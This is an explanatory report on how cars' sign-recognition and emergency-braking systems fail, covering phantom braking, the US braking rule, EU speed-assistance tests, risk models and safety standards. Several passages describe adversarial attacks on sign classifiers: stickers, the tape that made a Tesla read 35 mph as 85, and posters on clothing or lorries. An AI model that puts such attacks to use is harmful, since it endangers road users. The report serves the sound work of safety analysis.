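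By the stopping formula, a car travelling at 15 m/s with a reaction time of 0.3 s can stop at a sign it recognises from 30 m away by braking at 4.4 m/s². If it recognised the sign only at 15 m, it would have to brake at 10.7 m/s², well above the maximum of 6.0 m/s². If the car brakes at 4.4 m/s², the driver following 15 m behind in the earlier example would stop with about 2 m to spare. The simulation counted only stops, so it does not show how often such a stop would cause a collision.

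On a motorway, the same range is too short for a false stop sign to stop the car. A car at 30 m/s that recognises the poster at 30 m and brakes at 6 m/s² loses only about 4.5 m/s before it passes. The gap to the car behind shrinks by roughly 7 m, provided that the braking car releases its brakes once it passes the sign. A false speed limit, however, continues to apply after the car has passed the sign. The researchers give the example of a false 5 km/h limit on a highway, which could cause a rear-end collision if the car braked suddenly for it.

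They also suggest putting the pattern on clothing or on the back of a vehicle. At motorway speed, a roadside poster is in range for only a second, but one on the back of a lorry stays in range for as long as the car follows it.

The DiffSign tests on production cars checked only what the cars displayed, so they did not show that either car would slow down by itself. The 2020 Tesla tests, which used phantoms and ordinary fake signs, are more direct evidence that a false sign can change what a production car does, but the cars ran older software.

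### Phantom braking without an attacker

Drivers have reported many cases of phantom braking, in which a car brakes when nothing requires it. NHTSA opened an investigation of Tesla's Model 3 and Model Y from the 2021 and 2022 model years after 354 complaints and no reported crashes (*Unexpected Brake Activation*, 2022). By the time it closed the case on 29 June 2026, the agency had received 1,182 complaints from a population of 695,000 cars, still with no reported crash or injury (*Unexpected Brake Activation*, 2026).

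NHTSA said it closed the case because the demonstrated hazard was low and incidents had dropped sharply. Reports fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). The agency noted that Tesla had released software updates in early 2022 to address the problem.

The decline was not immediate. If all these counts use the same definition, about 760 of the 1,182 complaints arrived between the opening of the case and the end of 2023, after the first updates. Publicity about the investigation may have prompted owners to report older incidents, and some owners may later have stopped reporting because they had got used to the braking. The problem seems to have become rarer, but the complaint counts do not measure how often it occurred.

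NHTSA assessed the hazard using the same reasoning as in the example of the two cars. Reuters reports that the braking did not move the cars sideways in their lanes or shorten the distance to the vehicle behind enough to cause a collision. These findings suggest that most incidents involved a small loss of speed, moderate braking or a sufficient gap, but they are not evidence that a full stop from motorway speed would be equally harmless.

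The absence of crashes among 1,182 complaints is fairly strong evidence that phantom braking rarely ends in a crash, because owners are more likely to report an incident that causes a crash than one that only alarms them. If the complaints were a random sample, zero crashes would still be compatible with a crash rate of about one in 400. The two fatal crashes of October 2025 do not contradict the finding, because the investigation did not cover the cars involved, both from the 2020 model year.

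Other carmakers' systems have caused more harm. Boigon (2024) reports in *Automakers say new automatic emergency braking standard will cause more false positives* that NHTSA had conducted 12 investigations of automatic emergency braking since 2014, seven of them still open. One concerned braking problems in about 3 million Hondas, with 50 reported injuries.

None of these figures counts braking for false signs separately. Shadows, bridges and cars in the next lane can also trigger phantom braking, and the complaint totals combine all causes. The figures indicate what tends to happen behind a car that brakes without reason, but not how often sign recognition causes the braking.

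### When drivers stop trusting the function

False braking can cause harm even if nobody hits the car. A driver who has experienced it a few times may switch the function off or press the accelerator when the car brakes for something real.

Suppose a function prevents 50 crashes a year in a fleet of 100,000 cars and causes two through false braking. If 4% of the drivers switch it off, it prevents about two fewer crashes each year, as many as false braking causes directly. The numbers are invented, but the example illustrates that false braking can do as much harm by leading a few drivers to switch the function off as it does by causing crashes. An attacker who repeatedly triggers false braking at one busy place could therefore do harm even if no car crashes there.

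The manufacturer may also respond by raising the confidence threshold, which reassures drivers but makes the car miss more signs. This may have happened with C2, the car that hiding attacks fooled in the 2024 tests.

US regulators have tried to stop drivers who distrust emergency braking from turning it off. The US standard prohibits a control whose only purpose is to turn the system off, and NHTSA (2024) refused carmakers' requests to allow one. Drivers who dislike the system therefore keep its benefits but can't avoid its errors. Sign-based functions are often easier to avoid. Tesla's cars, for example, slow for stop signs only while cruise control or automatic steering is on.

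### The dispute over the American braking rule

The most detailed public argument about false braking concerns Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127 (FMVSS 127), which requires new cars to brake automatically when they are about to hit a vehicle or a pedestrian. The standard does not cover traffic signs, but it raises the same question of how much false braking to accept in return for fewer missed dangers.

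NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, the final rule of 2024, estimates that the standard will save at least 362 lives and prevent or lessen 24,321 injuries a year. Cars must avoid all contact with the target in a series of track tests, in some of them from speeds of up to 100 km/h. They must also pass two tests in which braking would be wrong:

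- In the trench plate test, the car drives at 80 km/h towards a steel plate that lies flat in its lane. The plate is 2.4 m wide, 3.7 m long and 25 mm thick, like those that cover holes at roadworks.
- In the pass-through test, the car drives between two stationary vehicles in the lanes to its left and right, which stand 4.5 m apart. Its own lane is clear.

In both tests, the system may add no more than 0.25 g (about 2.5 m/s²) to any braking by the driver. In the motorway example, if the first car braked at this rate, the car behind would never come closer than about 26 m. Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, wanted a limit of zero because passengers notice braking at 0.25 g and it could distract the driver. NHTSA replied that such small decelerations are hard to measure and unlikely to lead to a crash.

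Carmakers and suppliers objected to the tests themselves. One suppliers' group argued that a manufacturer could program a car to pass any specific test, and that sensors no longer have the weaknesses these two tests are meant to detect. Volkswagen and Hyundai questioned whether the scenarios resemble real driving. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' main American association, argued that two scenarios cannot show how well a system separates real dangers from false ones.

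NHTSA largely accepted that last point and described the tests as a minimum. It kept them because they cover known weaknesses of earlier sensors, and because it didn't think being unable to test every situation justified testing none. It also warned that it may treat excessive false braking as a safety defect even if a car passes the tests. Neither test includes a traffic sign, so a car that brakes hard for a poster could pass both.

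The carmakers' larger complaint was that the standard would increase false braking. Boigon reports that the Alliance, in its petition against parts of the rule, predicted that the standard "will induce new incremental rear-end collisions" because following drivers would not expect the car ahead to brake. The Alliance argued that higher test speeds force a system to predict a collision earlier.

A car braking at 7 m/s² needs about 9 m to stop from 40 km/h and 35 m from 80 km/h, so at the higher speed it has to decide whether to brake when the object is about four times as far away. At that distance the object looks smaller and has more time to move out of the way, so the system has to act on weaker evidence and will probably make more mistakes.

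The Alliance's proposal to permit light contact is less convincing as a remedy for false braking. The petitioners asked NHTSA to allow contact at up to 10 km/h. That would let a car travelling at 80 km/h start braking about half a metre later, which gives the system an extra 0.025 s. The change would allow for some differences between cars and test tracks, but would add hardly any time to check whether the danger is real.

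Whether more false braking would cause more rear-end collisions also depends on the car behind. If its automatic braking reacts in 0.5 s, it loses only 15 m of gap, instead of 45 m, when the car ahead brakes to a stop from 30 m/s, and the cars in the motorway example do not collide. The standard could therefore increase false stops at first and make each one less dangerous as more cars comply. The Alliance's prediction is most plausible for the early years, when many of the following cars are older.

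NHTSA rejected the request to allow contact in November 2024. It pointed out that one car it had tested met the requirements, even though the car cost less than the average new car and its maker had not designed it to meet them. In a separate Insurance Institute for Highway Safety test at 70 km/h, the share of vehicles that avoided a stationary target in every run rose from 10% to 56% within one model year. These results show that cars can avoid more collisions, but a test with a real target in the lane does not measure how often the same cars brake for nothing.

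The agency has since become less confident. On 24 November 2026, it proposed moving major carmakers' deadline for automatic emergency braking from September 2029 to September 2031, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. Preliminary tests had shown that 2025 models still struggle to avoid contact consistently at high speed and in low light. The agency also asked the public for data on false braking and the risks of unexpected braking, which suggests it does not consider the carmakers' objection settled.

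Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, reports that Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the delay unnecessary and said it endangers everyone on the road. Despite the wording of NHTSA's headline, the extension is only a proposal, and the public can comment for 60 days after it is officially published. According to Nelson Mullins' *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, a court challenge to the standard is on hold, and the 2029 deadline applies unless NHTSA adopts the change.

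## What happens when a car reads one sign as another?

A misread sign does harm only if it makes the car or its driver do something different from what the actual sign requires. If a car mistakes a slippery-road warning for a sharp-bend warning, perhaps only the symbol on the dashboard changes. If it mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign, it doesn't stop. The direction of the error matters too, because a car that reads a limit of 50 km/h as 80 may speed, while one that reads 80 as 50 may hold up traffic.

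| True sign | Reported sign | What the car may do |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Limit 80 | Cross without stopping, perhaps while accelerating |
| Limit 80 | Stop | Stop where nobody expects it |
| Stop | Yield | Slow down and give way, but not stop |
| Limit 50 | Limit 80 | Drive too fast until the next correct reading |
| Limit 80 | Limit 50 | Brake, then drive too slowly |
| Slippery road | Sharp bend | Show the wrong symbol |

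Misreading a stop sign can be worse than missing it. Suppose a car approaches at 54 km/h on cruise control that adopts the speed limits it reads. If the car misses the sign, it enters the intersection at 54 km/h. If it reads the sign as a 45 mph (72 km/h) limit, as the RP2 stickers made a classifier do, it may speed up. At 72 km/h it would have about 80% more kinetic energy. No one has shown this on a real car, although ITPro's *McAfee researchers trick Tesla autopilot with a strip of tape* says a sticker study of this kind set an automated car in motion. The RP2 researchers tested only networks that classified pictures.

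The effect also depends on the previous speed limit. If a car leaves an 80 zone and reads the new 50 sign as 80, it keeps its speed, as if it had missed the sign. But if the sign only repeats an existing limit of 50, missing it changes nothing, while reading it as 80 may make the car accelerate.

Some signs matter little to a car unless it mistakes them for others. Maletzky, Thumfart and Wruß (2021), in *Comparing the Machine Readability of Traffic Sign Pictograms in Austria and Germany*, kept signs such as the ban on animal-drawn vehicles in their tests because a classifier might mistake one for a sign that drivers must obey. They trained 108 classifiers on artificial images of 24 sign types, and the classifiers did poorly on pictogram designs they had not been trained on, including the neighbouring country's. Carmakers usually train on signs from many countries, so the experiment probably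 overstates how often a car misreads signs after crossing a border.

### The 35 mph sign that a Tesla read as 85

In February 2020, the computer security company McAfee reported that a strip of tape on a speed limit sign had made a Tesla accelerate. Its researchers had begun with a webcam and their own sign classifier. They used stickers to make the classifier read a stop sign as "Added Lane" and a 35 mph sign as 45. When they moved on to real cars, they chose speed limit signs because they believed cars of the time did not yet brake for stop signs.

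The researchers tested a 2016 Model S and a 2016 Model X, whose cameras used the EyeQ3 chip from the supplier Mobileye. With four stickers on a 35 mph sign, the display showed 85. The researchers removed stickers to find out when the attack would fail, but the misreading persisted. Eventually they needed only a piece of black tape, about 2 inches (5 cm) long, that extended the middle bar of the 3. Many people who saw the sign did not notice the change.

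When the driver double-tapped the lever, the car's cruise control set its target speed to the camera's incorrect reading of the limit. The car began to accelerate towards 85 mph, and the driver braked well before it got there. No one was hurt, and McAfee did not consider the attack a serious risk to motorists, according to Claims Journal's *Electrical Tape on Sign Tricked a Tesla Into Speeding in a Test* (2020).

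The driver therefore had two chances to prevent harm, by not accepting the new target and by braking. If the car gained 2 m/s every second, it would need about 11 seconds and 300 m to get from 35 to 85 mph. After three seconds it would be travelling at about 48 mph. An attentive driver would have time to step in, but a distracted one could pass several junctions while the car sped up.

McAfee told Tesla and Mobileye about the attack more than four months before publishing it. Neither company announced plans to fix the existing cars, but Mobileye said that newer versions of its camera dealt with the problem. In very limited testing on a 2020 vehicle with the latest Mobileye camera, the attack did not appear to work. CBS News reported that Tesla had stopped using Mobileye's cameras in 2016, and McAfee wrote that the newest Teslas did not seem to read traffic signs. Teslas do read signs now,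 so the 2020 result describes old hardware and an early version of the cruise control.

Mobileye also disputed that this was an adversarial attack. According to *How a piece of tape tricked a Tesla*, the company argued that such changes can confuse people too, and that it had not designed the system for fully autonomous driving. The objection has some force, because the tape simply makes a 3 look more like an 8, without the optimisation used for adversarial patterns. But drivers can also judge a limit by the road, and few would believe the 85 mph limit that the Tesla accepted on a road built for 35.

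### How much more dangerous is a higher speed?

In 2024, 11,288 people died in speed-related crashes in the United States, 29% of all road deaths, according to IIHS's *Intelligent speed assistance protocol* (2026). Higher speed makes crashes both more likely and more severe.

The effect on severity is clearest for pedestrians. Hussain, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *The relationship between impact speed and the probability of pedestrian fatality*, combined 20 studies of pedestrians hit by the front of a vehicle. The odds of death rose by 11% for each additional km/h of impact speed.

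| Impact speed | Risk of death |
|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 5% |
| 37 km/h | 10% |
| 59 km/h | 50% |
| 69 km/h | 75% |
| 80 km/h | 90% |

These risk estimates are probably too high, because many of the older studies included too large a share of fatal crashes and did not correct for it. Hussain and colleagues cite a review that put the risk at 60 km/h at about 20%, whereas early studies had put it at 80% to 90%. They also found signs that journals had favoured studies with stronger effects. The risk still rises steeply with speed in the corrected studies.

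Impact speed tells us how bad a collision is, but not how many there will be. Elvik, Vadeby and colleagues (2019), in *Updated estimates of the relationship between speed and road safety*, analysed what happened after authorities changed speed limits or enforcement. Two formulas fitted the data very well. If the speed changes from v₀ to v₁ (in km/h), the number of deaths is multiplied by

(v₁/v₀)^5.5  or  e^(0.08·(v₁ − v₀))

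For crashes that injure someone, the exponent in the Power Model is about 4 and the coefficient in the Exponential Model is about 0.06. Elvik and colleagues found the same relationship for individual drivers as for traffic as a whole, so a car that speeds up is at greater risk even if the cars around it don't speed up.

### 50 read as 80, and 80 read as 50

Suppose a car drives at exactly the speed limit it reads. The table compares its risk with that of the same car on the same road at the true limit.

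| | 50 read as 80 | 80 read as 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths, Power Model | × 13 | × 0.08 |
| Deaths, Exponential Model | × 11 | × 0.09 |
| Injury crashes, Power Model | × 6.6 | × 0.15 |
| Injury crashes, Exponential Model | × 6.0 | × 0.17 |

The exact factors are uncertain. A jump of 30 km/h is large for models that Elvik and colleagues fitted in steps of 10 km/h. A simpler average of their data gave an exponent of 4.4 for deaths, which would reduce the factor of 13 to about 8. Speed also has a smaller effect in towns, where many 50 km/h limits are, than on rural roads, according to Elvik's *The Power Model of the relationship between speed and road safety*. But reading 50 as 80 would be dangerous even if the relationship were much weaker.

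Suppose a pedestrian steps out 25 m ahead of a car that reacts in 0.3 s and brakes at 6 m/s². At 50 km/h, the car stops after about 20 m. If it is travelling at 80 km/h because it misread the sign, it needs 48 m to stop, so it hits the pedestrian at about 60 km/h. The risk of death at that speed is about 50% by Hussain and colleagues' estimate and 20% by the lower one.

When the car reads a speed limit as lower than it is, the models predict fewer deaths, because they count only the benefit of driving more slowly. They leave out the risks of braking suddenly and of driving more slowly than the surrounding traffic. If the car slows from 80 to 50 km/h at 3 m/s², and the driver behind brakes equally hard 1.5 s later, the gap between them shrinks by 12.5 m. They collide only if the driver behind was following by less than about 0.6 s.

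After braking, the car obstructs traffic that is moving 30 km/h faster. Some drivers will overtake, which on a two-lane road means driving towards oncoming traffic. Elvik (2014), in *Speed and road safety*, found that crashes are more common when speeds vary more, but that researchers could not yet describe the relationship with a formula. We therefore have no reliable factor for this part of the harm. According to the models, though, the slower car avoids about 84% of its usual injury crashes, so braking and obstruction would have to cause nearly that many new ones before the error made the road more dangerous overall.

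Reading an 80 km/h limit as 50 seems unlikely to be dangerous on a quiet road, but danger is much more plausible when a car reads a motorway limit as 5 or 10 km/h. A rule that reading a limit as too low is always safe would therefore be wrong, even though it holds for many pairs of signs.

### The test that European cars must pass

Every new car in the European Union must have intelligent speed assistance, which provides a large everyday test of misread speed limits. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) requires the system to have the correct limit for at least 90% of the total distance on a 400 km drive, and for at least 80% of the distance on each of urban roads, rural roads, and motorways or similar roads. At least 15% of the drive must be in the dark. A separate test checks that the car shows a new limit no later than two seconds after passing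 the sign.

A car can therefore pass after driving 40 of the 400 km with the wrong limit. The score is the correct distance divided by the total distance, so reading 50 as 80 for 10 km counts the same as reading 80 as 50 for 10 km. Reading a limit as 10 km/h too high also counts the same as reading it as 50 km/h too high over the same distance.

The requirements apply only to signs in good condition. They exclude signs that are partly covered or whose appearance is affected by significant damage, including vandalism. A sign with tape across a digit would probably be excluded, so approval provides almost no evidence about whether a car can resist an attack.

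### Wrong for 9% of the distance, or for a quarter of the signs

Thatcham Research, the British vehicle safety organisation, drove three cars for just over 4,500 miles (about 7,200 km). It scored them on the European measure of distance and on whether they showed the correct limit each time the limit changed. The first two columns of results below come from Auto Express. The last column is an estimate of the length of a typical error as a share of the distance between two changes of limit. It assumes that every error began at a change and that the stretches with errors were of average length.

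| Car | Correct by distance | Correct at changes | Estimated length of an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MG ZS | 91.3% | 74.3% | 34% |
| Tesla Model Y | Nearly 98% | 82.6% | 12% |
| BMW i5 | 98.4% | 90.3% | 17% |

The measures differ because a car can misread a change of limit and correct itself soon afterwards. On a long motorway with one limit, a single correct reading also counts for many kilometres. But drivers most need the information when the limit changes. A car that keeps to the old limit for a few hundred metres after entering a village may pass most of the houses in that distance.

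Autocar reports that the errors at speed limit changes include signs the system did not recognise at all, so the error rate counts missed signs as well as misread ones. The two look alike to the driver, because a missed sign leaves the previous limit on the display.

Thatcham's engineers also noticed that the Tesla's errors were usually 10 mph in either direction, while the BMW made the fewest errors but was often off by much more. By the Exponential Model, driving 20 mph too fast adds about 3.6 times as much risk of an injury crash as driving 10 mph too fast over the same distance. A car with fewer errors could therefore be more dangerous if its errors were larger and mostly too high. The published results do not give the direction of each error, so we cannot compare the three cars' risk this way.

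All three sometimes displayed limits that do not exist in Britain, such as 5, 10, 15 and 100 mph. Awan (2026) reports in *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework* that such a reading can cause harsh braking or acceleration in a car whose adaptive cruise control follows the displayed limit. The McAfee test relied on the same mechanism, but with an attacker. Thatcham wants carmakers to filter out limits that the country does not use. This would remove a reading of 100 mph in Britain, but not a reading of 80 km/h from a 50 km/h sign in a country that uses both limits.

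Three cars are a small sample, though Thatcham says their systems represent 10% of those in new cars. Euro NCAP, which awards safety ratings to new cars, had rated speed assistance in the MG and the BMW 5 Series as "adequate" after drives of about 60 miles. It is now introducing road tests of around 1,200 miles in at least three countries, according to Autocar.

### When the camera and the map disagree

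Most roads in such a test are also on a map that includes speed limits. According to Euro NCAP, the MG ZS Hybrid combines limits from a map with live camera readings to handle fixed, variable and temporary signs. The map supplies the limit when a sign is dirty or hidden, and the camera picks up recent changes.

European rules prevent a carmaker from relying on the map alone. In one approval test, examiners put up at least three different speed limit signs that are not in the car's map data. The car has to recognise them with its camera or an equivalent method, such as information shared by other vehicles. Carmakers must also offer map updates at least once a year, free for the first seven years.

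It is difficult to choose between the camera and the map when they give different but plausible limits. A draft of the European regulation, with changes marked by the road safety group ETSC, would always give a real sign precedence over other information. This is right when the map limit is 80 and a temporary sign at roadworks shows 50, but wrong when the map limit is 50 and someone has altered the sign so that the camera reads 80. In both cases the car has the same kind of evidence, a recent reading that contradicts an older record.

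### Why can the driver override it?

A system that may be wrong for a tenth of the distance cannot safely override the driver's choice of speed. The European Commission describes intelligent speed assistance as a function that helps drivers, who remain in full control of their speed. The manual must explain that drivers are responsible for obeying the actual limit, even if the car displays a different one.

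Carmakers can choose between a system that warns the driver and one that limits the speed. With a warning system, whether the driver notices a misread sign depends on whether the car has read the limit as too low or too high. Someone driving at 80 km/h in an 80 zone that the car has read as 50 sees a flashing symbol and may hear a warning sound after about three seconds, which is annoying. Reading the limit as too high is more dangerous, but someone driving at 75 km/h in a 50 zone that the car has read as 80 gets no warning.

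This may help explain why drivers dislike the function. The German motoring club ADAC reports that frequent recognition errors cause false warnings, and that drivers then switch the system off. The system comes back on each time the car starts.

A system that limits the speed reduces engine power and, in cars and vans, may also brake. It must not slow the vehicle at more than 3 m/s², the braking rate in the example of 80 read as 50. The driver can override it by pressing the accelerator harder, and the carmaker may not require the driver to floor the pedal. The override lasts until the car slows to the limit the system has read, the driver takes their foot off the pedal for more than six seconds, or the system reads a lower limit.

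Drivers can press the accelerator to override a limit that the car has read too low, but this doesn't help when it has read the limit too high. If the car reads 50 as 80, the speed limiter does not make it accelerate, but it no longer holds the car to 50, so the driver has to know the true limit and keep to it. Cruise control that adopts the misread limit is more dangerous, because the car speeds up unless the driver intervenes.

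The regulation also requires carmakers to report how much of the time or distance drivers travel with the system switched off, and how much they travel while overriding the limit it has read. These figures could show how widely drivers accept the function, but not how often it misreads signs, because they do not distinguish drivers who override a correct limit to speed from those who override a wrong limit to keep up with traffic.

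## Is a missed sign worse than a false one?

A missed stop sign can send a car into crossing traffic, while a false one usually makes it brake on a clear road. Misses look like the worse error, and some simulations support this. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) simulated attacks that made the vehicle ahead briefly disappear from a car's perception. When that vehicle disappeared for more than 0.4 s, the car braked about 0.6 s late and collided in 27.3% of highway runs. Misses did more harm than any other perception error in the study.

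Carmakers have often tuned emergency braking to allow extremely few false alarms, even though it then misses more hazards. According to *Vision Zero* (2019), they do this because the systems brake so abruptly. At that time, the systems worked only at low speed, because false braking is much more dangerous at high speed.

Neither example applies directly to traffic signs, because a missed stop sign leads to a collision only if someone is crossing. Which error is worse depends on how much harm each one causes in a particular place and how often it happens.

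### How sure must the car be?

Let p be the probability that an object is a real sign, C_FN the cost of missing a real sign and C_FP the cost of reporting a false one. Correct decisions cost nothing for now. If the system reports the sign, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p)·C_FP. If it ignores the sign, the expected cost is p·C_FN. Reporting is cheaper when

(1 − p)·C_FP < p·C_FN

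which gives the threshold

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

Elkan (2001) derived the general rule in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, and *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) gives this short form. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. If a miss costs ten times as much as a false sign, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%, so the car should report a stop sign even if it is 90% sure that there is none. The threshold is 50% if the costs are equal, and about 91% if a false sign costs ten times as much as a miss.

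In practice, correct decisions also cost something. A car that stops at a real stop sign loses time and runs a small risk of being hit from behind. *From Confidence Scores to Decision Consequences* (2026), which deals with the detection of a heart rhythm disorder, includes these costs:

p ≥ (C_FP − C_TN) / ((C_FP − C_TN) + (C_FN − C_TP))

C_TP is the cost of correctly reporting something and C_TN the cost of correctly ignoring it. In the medical example, the threshold fell from 38% to 22% as the assumed probability of a stroke rose from 2.5% to 5.5%. For a stop sign, C_TP and C_TN may hardly matter. If a false sign costs 1, a miss 10 and a correct stop 0.2, including the cost of the correct stop raises the threshold only from 9.1% to 9.3%. Elkan warns against measuring costs from different baselines, so anyone who counts the delay caused by a false stop must also count the delay caused by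 a correct one.

The rule also requires a true probability, and a detector's score usually isn't one. The score depends on how common real signs were in the training data. If half of the training examples were real signs, a score of 0.9 may mean odds of 9 to 1 that a sign is real. If only one candidate in 100 on the road is real, Elkan's correction changes those odds to 9 to 99, a probability of about 8%, which is below the 9% threshold.

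This correction assumes that real signs and other objects look much as they did in training. An attacker breaks that assumption by designing a poster to get a high score. A score of 0.95 is then almost no evidence that the sign is real, however carefully the engineers chose the threshold.

### A quiet junction, a busy one and a motorway

The next table applies the rule to a quiet junction, a busy junction and a motorway. At either junction, the car may miss a real stop sign or see a false one. On the motorway, it may miss a lower limit at roadworks or see a false limit of 5 km/h and brake hard. The chance of meeting crossing traffic is 1% at the quiet junction and 43% at the busy one, as in the earlier example with 20 and 1,000 vehicles an hour. Of these encounters, 30% end in a collision. The other numbers are invented.

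| | Quiet junction | Busy junction | Motorway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a miss causes a collision | 0.3% | 13% | 0.1% |
| Harm in that collision | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| **Cost of a miss** | **0.3** | **13** | **0.1** |
| Chance that a false sign causes a collision | 0.2% | 4% | 5% |
| Harm in that collision | 20 | 20 | 100 |
| **Cost of a false sign** | **0.04** | **0.8** | **5** |
| Miss compared with false sign | 7.5 times | 16 times | 0.02 times |
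| **Threshold** | **12%** | **6%** | **98%** |

A miss does 43 times as much harm at the busy junction as at the quiet one, but the ratio between the harms of the two errors only about doubles. A quiet road has less traffic behind the car as well as less crossing traffic, so both errors are less harmful there. On the motorway, a false sign is worse than a miss, so the car should be almost certain before it brakes hard for a limit of 5 km/h.

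The ratio can also change from one moment to the next. If a lorry is following closely on the quiet road, the chance that a false stop causes a collision might rise from 0.2% to 10%. The expected harm from a false sign would then rise from 0.04 to 2, and the threshold from 12% to 87%, so no fixed threshold can be right for all these situations.

The harm from a false sign also depends on how the car responds. *Vision Zero* proposes braking earlier and more smoothly, so that braking for a false sign doesn't jolt the driver or surprise the one behind. This makes false alarms less harmful and allows a lower threshold, even at high speed.

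### Cost per error and total risk

The total risk from an error is the harm it causes multiplied by how often it happens. A car has more chances to report a false sign than to miss a real one, because it can report a false sign in any camera frame but can miss a sign only where one stands. A drive of 1,000 km at an average of 50 km/h takes 20 hours, in which a camera that takes 20 frames a second records 1.44 million frames. Suppose the route has 200 stop signs, and the carmaker wants each error to happen no more than once in 100,000 km. The car must then miss no more than one stop sign in 20,000 and report a false one in no more than one frame in 144 million.

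The following example weights a miss at 10 and a false sign at 1. The table shows the errors per 1,000 km before and after an engineer lowers the threshold.

| | Missed signs | False signs | Risk from misses | Risk from false signs | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher threshold | 2 | 14 | 20 | 14 | 34 |
| Lower threshold | 1 | 30 | 10 | 30 | 40 |

At the higher threshold, misses are much rarer than false signs but account for more of the risk. Lowering the threshold prevented one miss and added 16 false signs. False signs then accounted for three times as much risk as misses, although each is only a tenth as harmful. Only one of the 17 additional detections (6%) was a real sign, which is below the 9% needed to justify reporting them.

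*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) applies a limit on total risk to emergency braking: a system meant to prevent rear-end collisions must not cause more of them than it could possibly prevent. The paper treats every unintended braking as a potential collision, which is stricter than necessary because many cause no harm. To show with 95% confidence that false braking happens less than once per million kilometres, a carmaker needs about 3 million km of driving without a single case.

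Driver complaints are a poor substitute for such tests. In *Cause-and-Effect Analysis of ADAS* (2022), false alarms made up 17.3% of the causes in complaints about driver assistance, and failures to respond made up 13.1%. But drivers notice when a car brakes for no reason and may not notice when it misses a sign, so these shares do not show which error is more common. They also do not measure the harm each error caused.

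### Severity, exposure and controllability

Carmakers have a formal method for rating hazards, ISO 26262, the main standard for malfunctions in a car's electronics. It uses three scales:

- **Severity** ranges from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries).
- **Exposure** ranges from E0 (incredible) to E4 (high probability). It describes how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous, not how often the malfunction happens.
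- **Controllability** ranges from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control). It describes how well the driver or other people can prevent the harm.

Together they determine the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D, which sets how strict the safety requirements are. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) gives a shortcut for the standard's table, which is to add the three numbers. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. A hazard with a lower sum, or with a zero on any scale, gets no ASIL.

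A false alarm can rank above a miss if the driver is less able to counteract it. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) analyses a system that brakes for pedestrians. Missing a pedestrian is the more severe hazard, but the driver can still brake. False braking is somewhat less severe, though it can also kill, and the driver has almost no chance to counteract it. If both hazards were rated S3 for severity and E4 for exposure, a miss with a controllability rating of C1 would get ASIL B, and false braking with C3 would get ASIL D.

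*Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System* (Becker, Yount and colleagues, 2018), a study for NHTSA, found a similar pattern for steering. With an attentive driver, it rated too little steering ASIL B and too much steering ASIL D. It rated both D if the driver was not paying attention, and also in cars at automation level 3 and above, where the driver does not have to watch the road constantly.

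A missed sign would probably also get a higher rating as the driver's role shrinks. The closest published rating is in *SaSeVAL* (2021), which considers an automated car that receives no warning of roadworks ahead and does not return control to the driver. It rates the hazard S3, E3 and C3, which gives ASIL C, because workers could die and the driver is not expected to watch the road. False braking can get the top rating, ASIL D, even when someone is driving, and *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) lists some kinds of unwanted braking as examples. Missed signs would therefore catch up with false ones as automation increases, and once both are rated ASIL D, the standard no longer ranks one above the other.

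The ratings depend on judgement. In *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,000 ratings from industrial projects, all about cars that accelerate or drive off unintentionally. Two engineers reviewed each case and agreed on about 90% of the entries, and a senior engineer settled the rest. That figure may overstate how well independent teams would agree, because the reviewers were checking existing analyses rather than producing their own. When Wu and colleagues gave the cases to nine language models, misjudged controllability was one of the main sources of error.

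Van Eikema Hommes (2016), in *Assessment of Safety Standards for Automotive Electronic Control Systems*, showed how exposure and controllability ratings can leave a deadly hazard with no ASIL. On a tightly curved motorway exit, a car using adaptive cruise control may fail to slow down and hit the vehicle ahead. The severity is S3, but if exposure is rated E2 and controllability C0 or C1, the hazard gets no ASIL in this situation. Its final rating may be higher, because the standard uses the worst situation in which the hazard can occur. Van Eikema Hommes also questioned whether there was evidence that drivers could control the car so easily.

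### When nothing in the car is broken

ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, but a camera can miss a sign with a sticker on it without malfunctioning. Becker and colleagues left such perception failures to a separate analysis. ISO 21448 covers them under the name "safety of the intended functionality". Hoss and colleagues explain that engineers applying this standard look for events, such as bad weather or poor reflections, that can expose a weakness in the system and trigger dangerous behaviour.

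Engineers can then rate the hazard with the same three scales. According to *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), they can estimate the severity of a collision from how much it changes the vehicles' speed. They also set a limit on acceptable risk, such as a maximum crash rate for each level of severity. The probability of dangerous behaviour is then

P(dangerous behaviour) = P(situation) · P(dangerous behaviour in that situation)

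A car may therefore make an error fairly often in a rare situation but only very seldom in a common one. This accounts for frequency more directly than an ASIL does.

Another option is to set a separate limit for each error. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) covers dangerous misses with a requirement to avoid a collision in a given scenario, and dangerous false alarms with a requirement to avoid unnecessary braking above a comfortable level. Each requirement gets its own integrity level. Hoss and colleagues report that UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products, similarly calls for manufacturers to provide both the false negative and the false positive rate. With separate limits, a carmaker cannot use a low rate of false alarms to offset a high rate of misses.

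### When someone causes the error on purpose

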